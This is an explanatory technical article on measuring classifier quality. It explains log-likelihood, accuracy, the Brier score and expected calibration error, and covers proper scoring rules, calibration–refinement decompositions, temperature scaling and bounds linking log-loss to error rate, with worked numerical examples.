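# Log-likelihood as a measure of calibration and accuracy, and why expected calibration error is hard to optimise

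## What log-likelihood, accuracy and calibration error measure

A probabilistic classifier takes an input and outputs a probability for each possible answer, for example 0.9 that a photograph shows a cat and 0.1 that it shows a dog. Large language models are also classifiers, because at each step they output a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A classifier's accuracy is how often its most probable answer is right. Its calibration is whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers given a probability of 0.8 are right about 80 percent of the time. A classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated, for example if it is right on 95 inputs in 100 but always gives its most probable answer a probability of 0.6.

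Checks of this kind began in weather forecasting. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the outcomes. In machine learning, interest surged after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that modern networks were more accurate but much worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier. Calibration metrics then multiplied, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counted 82.

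Log-likelihood, which engineers maximise when they train many neural networks, depends on both accuracy and calibration, while expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers, claims that log-likelihood is highly correlated with accuracy, so the more accurate of two models will probably also have the higher log-likelihood. It also claims that one cannot optimise ECE-like scores directly. Whether and how far these claims hold depends on the exact definitions.

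### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0 for one photograph. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. Cat is the top answer, and its probability, 0.665, is the model's confidence.

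Over $n$ test inputs with true classes $y_i$ and top answers $\hat{y}_i$, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confidence does not enter the formula. A photograph of a cat counts the same whether the network gave cat 0.4 or 0.99, as long as no other class got more.

### Log-loss, perplexity and the Brier score

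Log-likelihood uses the information that accuracy throws away. It is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class:

$$\text{LL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

Probabilities never exceed 1, so the log-likelihood is never positive. Most people flip the sign and call the result log-loss, negative log-likelihood (NLL) or cross-entropy, where lower is better. The loss is 0.105 when the true class is given probability 0.9, 0.693 at probability 0.5, 2.303 at 0.1, and infinite at zero. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that cases where the true class had a low probability can dominate the average.

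For a language model the true class is the token that actually came next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook draft, point out that a long product of numbers below 1 soon becomes too small for a computer to handle. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The usual way to report the result is perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss per token:

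$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens and $t_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) interprets a log-loss of 2, which is a perplexity of about 7.4, as equivalent to the model choosing uniformly among about seven tokens at each step. Both measures depend on how a model's tokeniser splits text, so they are unsuitable for comparing models with different tokenisers. To compare such models, *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses bits per byte, the total log-loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes.

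The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it at the US Weather Bureau as a way of grading forecasters that would not tempt them to shade their forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probabilities and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{i,k} - o_{i,k})^2$$

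where $o_{i,k}$ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for complete certainty in something that did not happen, so it has a ceiling, which log-loss lacks. Brier's own ten sample forecasts of rain or no rain scored 0.19. A forecaster who said fifty-fifty every time would have scored 0.5. Conventions vary, and published figures are comparable only within one of them: many people now halve Brier's quantity, and Ashukha and colleagues divide it by the number of classes.

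Log-loss and the Brier score also differ in how they treat the classes that did not occur. If class 1 occurs, the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have the same log-loss, because it depends only on the probability of the true class. Their Brier scores are 0.08 and 0.06.

### Three forms of calibration

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single forecast of 0.7 cannot be checked for calibration, because the event either happens or does not. In Lane's example, a classifier makes ten predictions at confidence 0.7 and is perfectly calibrated on that set if seven of them are right. This description is nearly sufficient for two classes. With three or more, each prediction contains several probabilities, and the three definitions in use differ in which of those probabilities must match the observed frequencies.

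| Form | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Top-label | $P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{p} = q) = q$ | Of the top answers with confidence 0.8, 80 percent are right |
| Per-class | $P(Y = k \mid p_k = q) = q$ for every class $k$ | Of the photographs with a fox probability of 0.1, a tenth show foxes, and so on for each class |
| Full-vector | $P(Y = k \mid \mathbf{p} = \mathbf{q}) = q_k$ for every class $k$ | Of the photographs with the output (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), those are the shares of cats, dogs and foxes |

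A model that meets the full-vector condition also meets the other two, but a model can meet both of those without meeting the full-vector condition. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three classes, in which the classifier predicts each of the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 equally often. Its confidence is always 0.6, and its top answer is right 60 percent of the time. Each class, taken alone, also occurs as often as predicted. But when the classifier predicts (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true class frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3).

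The motivating example is a self-driving car. Two classifiers both give 0.9 to "no creature" in the camera image, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to a person and the other to an animal. A check on the top answer alone treats the two outputs as identical, although the car might need to act differently on them.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that the first condition is inadequate even for the top answer. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient. A model diagnoses disease 1 in the first kind and disease 2 in the second, each time with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20 percent of the time and the second is always right. The model satisfies the condition because its average accuracy is 60 percent, but 0.6 is the wrong confidence for both diagnoses. Gupta and Ramdas would group predictions by predicted class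 as well as by confidence. They call this stricter requirement "top-label calibration" and the original one "confidence calibration", whereas Lane treats the two names as synonyms. ECE is based on the original condition, which comes from Guo and colleagues.

Full-vector calibration would resolve these complaints, but checking it requires many predictions with nearly the same list of probabilities. Gupta and Ramdas consider it infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes, which helps explain why most published calibration figures cover only the top answer.

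### Expected calibration error on ten predictions

Even for the top answer, exact repeats of a confidence value are rare, since confidence is a continuous number. Guo and colleagues therefore sort predictions by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

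$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

(Ashukha and colleagues print a version in which the probability of the true class stands in for confidence. This looks like a slip, because their text describes ECE in terms of the maximum probability.)

Here are ten photographs and the output of a classifier that labels each one as a cat or a dog. With only two classes, a wrong answer at confidence 0.9 means the classifier gave the true class a probability of 0.1.

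| Photograph | Confidence | Top answer | Probability of true class | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.90 | right | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| 5 | 0.85 | right | 0.85 | 0.163 |
| 6 | 0.75 | right | 0.75 | 0.288 |
| 7 | 0.70 | right | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| 8 | 0.65 | right | 0.65 | 0.431 |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 0.60 | 0.511 |
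| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.45 | 0.799 |

Eight of the ten top answers are right, so accuracy is 0.8. The losses add up to 5.06, for an average log-loss of 0.506 and a log-likelihood of −0.506. Photograph 4 accounts for nearly half of the total loss. A classifier that answered fifty-fifty every time would have a log-loss of 0.693. The Brier score, in Brier's own convention, is 0.317.

Suppose expected calibration error (ECE) uses five bins of width 0.2. With two classes, confidence is always at least 0.5, so only the upper three bins can contain predictions.

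| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.8, up to 1.0 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 2 | 0.575 | 0.50 | 0.075 |

The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.075 = 0.16. Ten predictions are far too few for a reliable estimate, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have about a one-in-three chance of getting all three photographs in the middle bin right.

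The classifier is overconfident in the top and bottom bins and underconfident in the middle one. The absolute value in the formula stops these errors from cancelling between bins, but errors within a bin still cancel. If all ten photographs are in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE is only 0.02. An ECE figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how the predictions were binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a medical imaging study from September 2026, also uses 15 bins but puts the same number of images in each, and it adds a measure without bins because ECE depends on the binning.

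ECE in this form tests only the top-label condition. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) proposed static calibration error for the per-class condition, which repeats the binning for each class's probability and averages the results over the classes.

### Temperature scaling

Engineers can often repair poor calibration after training, without touching the network. Such a repair is a form of post-processing, and the simplest one in common use is temperature scaling. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

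$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0 then gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Confidence falls from 0.867 to 0.506, but cat remains the top answer because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change accuracy. All three probabilities approach one third at very high temperatures, and the confidence approaches 1 as the temperature nears zero. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only method that applies a linear transformation to the logits without ever changing a top answer.

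To choose $T$, we find the value that gives the lowest log-loss on labelled examples the network did not see in training. Mattei and Loureiro show that this search is easy because the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, with a single minimum provided the model makes at least one mistake on those examples. At the minimum, the observed log-loss equals the log-loss expected if the model's probabilities were true. An overconfident model starts with a higher log-loss than its probabilities imply, so the fit raises $T$ above 1 until the two are equal. If the model makes no mistakes on the examples, the fit pushes $T$ towards zero and the model's confidence towards certainty. This is a real risk when the sample is small.

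Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number called the temperature, cut ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent in a 110-layer image network that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. In language models, the same number controls how random the generated text is, though users usually set it by hand.

Temperature changes log-likelihood but not accuracy, so two models can swap order in a log-likelihood ranking only because one had a worse temperature after training. Ashukha and colleagues therefore compare models only at each model's best temperature, and they call the resulting score the calibrated log-likelihood. They split the test set randomly in half, fit the temperature on each half, measure the log-likelihood on the other, and average over five such splits. They report that this score correlates more strongly with accuracy than the raw log-likelihood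 does.

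## Why honest probabilities get the best log score, and what the score adds up

Engineers minimise log-loss when they train a neural network and again when they fit the temperature afterwards. This makes sense only because the true probabilities give the lowest log-loss on average. The proof is short, and the same algebra splits any model's log-loss into a part caused by poor calibration and a part that no recalibration can remove.

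### The proof

Suppose $K$ classes occur with true probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$, and a forecaster reports $p_1, \dots, p_K$. Class $k$ occurs with probability $q_k$ and then brings a loss of $-\log p_k$, so the expected log-loss is

$$L(p, q) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k$$

A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an expected loss of $L(q, q)$. This is the entropy of the outcome, $H(q)$, which runs from 0 when one class is certain to $\log K$ when all classes are equally likely. The extra cost of any other report is

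$$L(p, q) - H(q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k} = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative. The logarithm of a positive number $x$ is at most $x - 1$, and the two are equal only at $x = 1$. With $p_k/q_k$ in place of $x$,

$$-\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\le\; \sum_k q_k \left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k p_k - \sum_k q_k \;\le\; 0$$

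where the sums run over the classes that can occur. Equality requires $p_k = q_k$ for every class, so no other report does as well as the true probabilities. That makes log-loss a strictly proper scoring rule. A rule is proper, but not strictly so, if the true probabilities can tie for first place.

If the chance of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected log-loss of 0.611. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 have expected losses of 0.693 and 0.765. A forecast of 1 has an infinite expected loss, because there is a 30 percent chance of no rain.

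The guarantee holds on average, and on any one rainy day a forecast of 0.9 scores better than one of 0.7. Silva Filho and colleagues use this distinction to explain how log-loss can be proper even though it ignores the probabilities of the classes that did not occur. If the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0), a forecast of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has the same loss as the true probabilities when class 1 occurs. When class 2 occurs, which is a fifth of the time, the forecast has a loss of 2.303, against 1.609 for the true probabilities. Over many cases, the forecast's average loss is 0.639, against 0.500 for the true probabilities.

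Some natural-looking scores do not give honest probabilities the best average score. Suppose forecasters earned points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened. With a 0.7 chance of rain, an honest forecaster would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one who said rain was certain would earn 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this linear score has the same flaw for forecasts of continuous quantities.

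### From Good's score to a theory of all proper scores

Gneiting and Raftery trace both the logarithmic score and the idea of propriety back at least to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy worked out the general form of all proper scores for a finite set of outcomes in 1956. The word "proper" apparently came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968. In 1971, Savage used strictly proper scores to define a person's subjective probability as whatever that person would report under such a score. This definition works because a forecaster's best report is the same under every strictly proper score. Gneiting and Raftery extended McCarthy's and Savage's characterisation to general outcomes, including continuous ones, in a report that became a journal article in 2007.

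A graph can show this result for two outcomes. The horizontal axis is the true chance of rain, $q$, and the vertical axis is expected loss. For log-loss, an honest forecaster's expected loss follows the entropy curve, which is 0 at both ends and 0.693 in the middle. If the forecast stays at 0.9 while the true chance varies, the expected loss is the straight line $0.105\,q + 2.303\,(1 - q)$. This line touches the curve at $q = 0.9$ and lies above it everywhere else, because the curve bends downwards. The vertical gap between them is the KL divergence. At $q = 0.7$, the line is at 0.765 and the curve is at 0.611, so the gap is 0.154.

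Any concave curve defines a proper score through its tangent lines. The score is strictly proper if the curve has no straight segments. The Brier score, in Brier's own convention, comes from the curve $2q(1 - q)$, which has no straight segments, so the score is strictly proper.

For accuracy, the curve is a tent with two straight sides, because an honest forecaster's error rate is the smaller of $q$ and $1 - q$. The lines for forecasts of 0.9 and 0.51 both run along the whole right-hand side, so the two forecasts get the same expected score. If the chance of rain is 0.7, every forecast above 0.5 is right 70 percent of the time and every forecast below 0.5 is right 30 percent of the time. Accuracy is therefore proper but not strictly proper. With more classes, any forecast that puts the most likely class first has the same expected accuracy as the true probabilities, whatever its confidence.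 Selecting a model for accuracy alone therefore gives no information about whether its probabilities can be believed.

### Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement

The proof uses the true probabilities of a single case, which nobody knows. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, gets around this by conditioning on the forecast. Take all the cases that received the same forecast $p$, and let $c$ be the frequencies with which the classes occur among them. The average log-loss in this group is $L(p, c)$, and by the algebra above it equals $\text{KL}(c \,\|\, p) + H(c)$. Averaging over all the groups gives

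$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log-loss}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(c \,\|\, p)] + \mathbb{E}[H(c)]$$

The first part, the calibration term, is zero exactly when every forecast matches the outcome frequencies in its group, which is the full-vector condition. The second part, the refinement term, is the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known and corrected. It is low when the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, and highest when they carry no information about the outcome.

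The derivation works for any strictly proper score, with a different distance and a different entropy each time:

| Score | Calibration term: average of | Refinement term: average of |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | $\sum_k c_k \log (c_k / p_k)$ | $-\sum_k c_k \log c_k$ |
| Brier score | $\sum_k (p_k - c_k)^2$ | $\sum_k c_k (1 - c_k)$ |

Weather forecasters first split the Brier score this way, with Sanders publishing a two-part version in 1963 and Murphy a three-part version in 1973. DeGroot and Fienberg (1982), in *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters*, derived the split for every proper score with two outcomes. Bröcker extended it to any number of outcomes, and reports learning of their result late in the work because atmospheric scientists hardly knew of it.

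*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that the refinement term is the lowest expected loss achievable by post-processing the model's outputs with some function. The calibration term is how much the best such function would reduce the model's expected loss.

### A forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.3

Suppose a forecaster says 0.9 on half of all cases and 0.3 on the other half. The event happens in 70 percent of the first half and 30 percent of the second. The forecasts of 0.3 are correct, and the forecasts of 0.9 are too high.

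The average log-loss on the first half is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765, of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.154 is the KL divergence between 0.7 and 0.9. The loss on the second half is 0.611, all of it entropy. The average log-loss over all cases is 0.688, made up of 0.077 for calibration and 0.611 for refinement.

For the ECE, a forecast of 0.3 counts as 0.7 confidence that the event will not happen, and that prediction is right 70 percent of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the ECE is 0.1. Overall accuracy is 70 percent.

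The table compares this forecaster with one who always says 0.5, and with a corrected version that says 0.7 wherever the original said 0.9.

| | Says 0.9 or 0.3 | Always says 0.5 | Says 0.7 or 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.688 | 0.693 | 0.611 |
| Calibration term | 0.077 | 0 | 0 |
| Refinement term | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.611 |
| Brier score | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| ECE | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% | 70% |

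The constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated because the event happens in half of all cases, but it does not distinguish one case from another. It has the best possible ECE, but the worst accuracy and, by a small margin, the worst log-loss in the table.

Murphy's three-part version explains why the margin is so small. It starts with the loss from always forecasting the overall frequency, here 0.693, subtracts the value of the information in the forecasts, which meteorologists call resolution, and adds the calibration term. For the first forecaster, this gives 0.693 − 0.082 + 0.077 = 0.688. Knowing which half a case belongs to lowers the loss by 0.082, but overconfidence adds back 0.077.

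### What recalibration cannot reach

Part of the refinement term is due to the model. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that gives everyone in a group a 0.6 risk of cancer. Sixty percent of them have cancer, so the classifier is calibrated on this group. But the group might consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20 percent do.

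The entropy of a 0.6 chance is 0.673, and this is the refinement term for the group. A model that could tell the subgroups apart would have a log-loss of 0 on the first and 0.500 on the second, or 0.250 on average. The difference of 0.423 is the grouping loss, the cost of giving the same forecast to cases whose true probabilities differ. The remaining 0.250 is irreducible loss, which even the best possible model would have with the same input data. Written out in full,

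$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log-loss}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(c \,\|\, p)] + \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(q \,\|\, c)] + \mathbb{E}[H(q)]$$

where $q$ now stands for the true class probabilities given everything in the input. The middle term is the grouping loss.

Silva Filho and colleagues split the log-loss into its parts for a toy data set of ten cases and three classes, in which the true probabilities are known by design. The total of 1.12 consists of 0.29 calibration loss, 0.19 grouping loss and 0.64 irreducible loss.

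Each part of the loss has to be reduced in a different way. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) points out that post-processing can reduce only the calibration term. To reduce the grouping loss, engineers have to change the model so that its output keeps more of the information in the input. To reduce the irreducible loss, they need richer inputs or better data, so this loss is "irreducible" only relative to the information the model receives.

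Calibration and accuracy don't measure grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier that is perfectly calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, yet outputs the wrong probability for every input. It outputs only 0.2 or 0.7. The true probabilities vary around these values without crossing 0.5, so its top answer is always the most likely one.

Grouping loss is also hard to measure, because its formula contains the unknown $q$. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. They take inputs that the model gives about the same confidence, say 0.7, and divide them into regions by their features. If the event happens 60 percent of the time in one region and 80 percent in another, the model must be giving the same confidence to cases with different probabilities. They found grouping loss in pre-trained image and language models, notably on data that differed from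 the training data.

### Estimating the two terms

The calibration and refinement terms depend on $c$ rather than $q$, but $c$ also has to be estimated from data. Counting outcomes among test cases with the same forecast gives an estimate, but forecasts rarely repeat exactly. If every forecast occurs only once, each group contains a single case, so its observed frequencies are 0 and 1 and its entropy is 0. The formula then assigns the entire log-loss to calibration, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

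Binning causes the opposite error, because gaps within a bin cancel. Berta and colleagues describe binned estimates as biased and inconsistent, meaning they need not approach the true value as the data grow. With many classes, most bins would be empty. Estimating refinement by subtracting estimated calibration from the total loss has the same problems. Berta and colleagues avoid bins by refitting the model's outputs, for example with temperature scaling, and using the remaining loss as the refinement term.

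The KL divergence is harder to estimate than the squared distance in the Brier score. With few cases per group, chance differences between the observed frequencies and $c$ inflate both estimates. If a perfectly calibrated forecast occurs ten times, its estimated KL divergence will average about 0.05, although the true value is zero. For the squared distance, the average excess is proportional to $c(1 - c)/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases in the group, and we can subtract an unbiased estimate of it. No exact correction exists for the KL divergence, because the average of any statistic computed from $n$ yes-or-no cases is a polynomial in $c$, and the KL divergence contains $c \log c$, which is not a polynomial.

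The KL divergence is even harder to estimate for rare events. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of one in a million when it happens once in a thousand cases. The KL divergence is 0.006. In a sample of 500 such cases, the event fails to appear about 60 percent of the time, and the estimate is then practically zero. If the event appears once, the estimate is 0.013, more than twice the true value. The true squared distance and both estimates of it are tiny, so a Brier estimate is more stable here mainly because the Brier score barely penalises the error.

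Gruber's doctoral thesis, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), proposes an estimator for the calibration terms of proper scores in general. Its bias disappears only as the sample grows, which is the best possible result for the KL divergence. For the Brier score, Prati and Johari's *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) states a version of Murphy's split that replaces the bins with a fitted non-decreasing curve. The log-loss itself doesn't depend on these methods, because it is a plain average over the test cases and needs no estimate of $c$.

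### Log score or Brier score

Both scores are strictly proper, so a forecaster with perfect knowledge would report the same probabilities under either, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently. If the forecaster above says 0.95 instead of 0.9, the log-loss rises to 0.773, well above the constant forecast's 0.693. The Brier score rises to 0.48, which is still better than the constant forecast's 0.50. Bröcker warns that once forecasts are miscalibrated, a proper score need not favour the better informed forecaster.

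The main argument for the log score is that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) cites a 1966 proof that with more than two outcomes, no other type of proper score has this property. The property also connects the log score to statistical inference. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the number by which the outcomes should multiply our odds on one forecaster over the other.

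The Brier score, by contrast, can favour a forecaster who gave the truth less probability. If class 1 occurs, the forecast (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a Brier score of 0.50, and (0.45, 0.275, 0.275) has a better score of 0.45. Bickel thinks students would find this unfair in an exam. In practice, though, the difference between the log and Brier scores often shrinks when they are added up over many questions. Bickel examined five years of a Stanford decision analysis exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. The rank correlation between the two scores was as low as 0.906 on single questions, but 0.991 for total exam scores.

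One argument for the Brier score is that it has a maximum, whereas log-loss has none. If a model gives the recorded class a probability of one in a million, the log-loss for that case is 13.8, which raises the average over 1,000 cases by about 0.014. That penalty is fair if the model made a serious error, but the model gets the same penalty if it was right and the test label is wrong. According to Decision Science News, Winkler avoided infinite losses in a 1971 experiment by treating every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This limits the loss to 6.9, but the score is no longer strictly proper, because all probabilities below 0.001 are scored the same.

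The Brier score is also symmetric. Forecasting 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 incurs the same penalty as forecasting 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9. Under log-loss, the penalties are 0.154 and 0.116 respectively. Savage proved for two outcomes, and Selten later in general, that only the quadratic score, of which Brier's is a version, has this symmetry. It may not always be desirable, since someone who insures against rare disasters may well want a larger penalty for errors towards certainty.

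Schervish showed in 1989, and Gneiting and Raftery restate, that under mild conditions every proper score for two outcomes is a weighted sum of the losses of decision makers who act at different probability thresholds. For example, a farmer might cover crops whenever the forecast chance of frost exceeds a threshold that depends on the cost of covering them compared with losing them. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log-loss weights a threshold $t$ by $1/(t(1-t))$, so a farmer with a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 0.5. The log score is therefore the better choice when decisions depend on small probabilities, provided the test labels are reliable. Accuracy puts all its weight on the threshold of 0.5, so a two-class forecast can change a great deal without changing accuracy, as long as it stays on the same side of 0.5.

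## How log-likelihood and accuracy constrain each other

A model with a very low log-loss cannot make many mistakes. One inequality limits the error rate (one minus accuracy) using the log-loss alone, and another limits how far the error rate can exceed the lowest achievable rate. These inequalities explain why log-loss and errors tend to fall together, but they don't guarantee that the model with the lower log-loss is more accurate. It can be less accurate than another model when one of the two is badly calibrated, and sometimes even when both are perfectly calibrated.

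### A wrong answer costs at least 0.693

Suppose a model's top answer is wrong. The top answer got at least as much probability as the true class, and the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the true class got at most 1/2. The loss on that case is therefore at least ln 2, or 0.693. Right answers never have a negative loss, so the average log-loss is at least 0.693 times the error rate:

$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{\text{log-loss}}{\ln 2}$$

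This relation holds on any test set, for any model and any number of classes. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) plots it as a rescaled log-loss curve lying above the step function that counts errors.

The bound is loose at ordinary losses. The predictions for the ten photographs of cats and dogs had an average log-loss of 0.506, which allows an error rate of up to 73 percent, but the actual rate was 20 percent. Above a log-loss of 0.693, which is a perplexity of 2, the bound exceeds 100 percent and is useless. A model would reach the bound only if it gave the true class a probability of 1 whenever it was right and almost exactly 1/2 whenever it was wrong.

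Calibrated models satisfy tighter bounds. Perplexity is the exponential of the log-loss, so 1/perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the true classes. This geometric mean is never above the ordinary mean of those probabilities, which is never above the average confidence. If the average confidence equals the accuracy, as it does for a calibrated model, accuracy is at least 1/perplexity. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, list this bound in terms of entropy, along with another that halves the ln 2 bound. Both apply to models that meet the full-vector condition, because the log-loss of such a model equals the entropy of the true class given the forecast.

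| Log-loss | Highest error rate, any model | Calibrated: 1 − 1/perplexity | Calibrated: half the ln 2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 39% | 36% |
| 1 | no limit | 63% | 72% |
| 2 | no limit | 86% | no limit |

High accuracy puts no comparable limit on log-loss. A model choosing among 1,000 classes could get every answer right with confidence barely above 0.001 and have a log-loss of about 6.9. If it makes even one mistake, its log-loss can be arbitrarily high.

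### How far the error rate can be from the best possible

The ln 2 bound is also loose for the best possible model. For the honest forecaster who gives a 0.7 chance of rain and has a log-loss of 0.611, the bound allows an error rate of 88 percent, but the actual rate is 30 percent. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) makes the same point about all bounds of this type.

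A more informative comparison is with the best possible model, the one that outputs the true probabilities $q$. Another model's excess log-loss is the amount by which its log-loss is higher, which is the average of $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. Its excess error is defined in the same way. The two are related by

$$\text{excess error} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess log-loss}}$$

To prove this, take one input. Let $i$ be the class with the highest true probability and $j$ the model's top answer. Choosing $j$ instead of $i$ raises the chance of error by $q_i - q_j$. Since the model ranked $j$ at least as high as $i$, $p_j - p_i$ is not negative, and adding it gives

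$$q_i - q_j \;\le\; (q_i - p_i) + (p_j - q_j) \;\le\; \sum_k |q_k - p_k| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two probability distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small. The bound still holds after averaging over inputs, because the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

Zhang (2004) proved the two-class version in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*. *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (2019) applies Pinsker's inequality to log-loss with many classes. Engineers usually train within a limited family of models that may not contain the best possible one. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves a square-root bound relative to the best member of the family, with correction terms that vanish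 if the family contains the best possible model.

The bound guarantees that if training minimises the log-loss, it also minimises the error rate. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss with this property "classification-calibrated", but the term does not mean that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

The guarantee is weak when log-loss is above its minimum. An excess log-loss of 0.1 allows an error rate up to 45 percentage points above the best possible, and 0.01 allows up to 14 points. Guaranteeing an error rate within one point of the best requires an excess log-loss of at most 0.00005. Nobody can measure excess log-loss directly on real data, because the log-loss of the best possible model is unknown.

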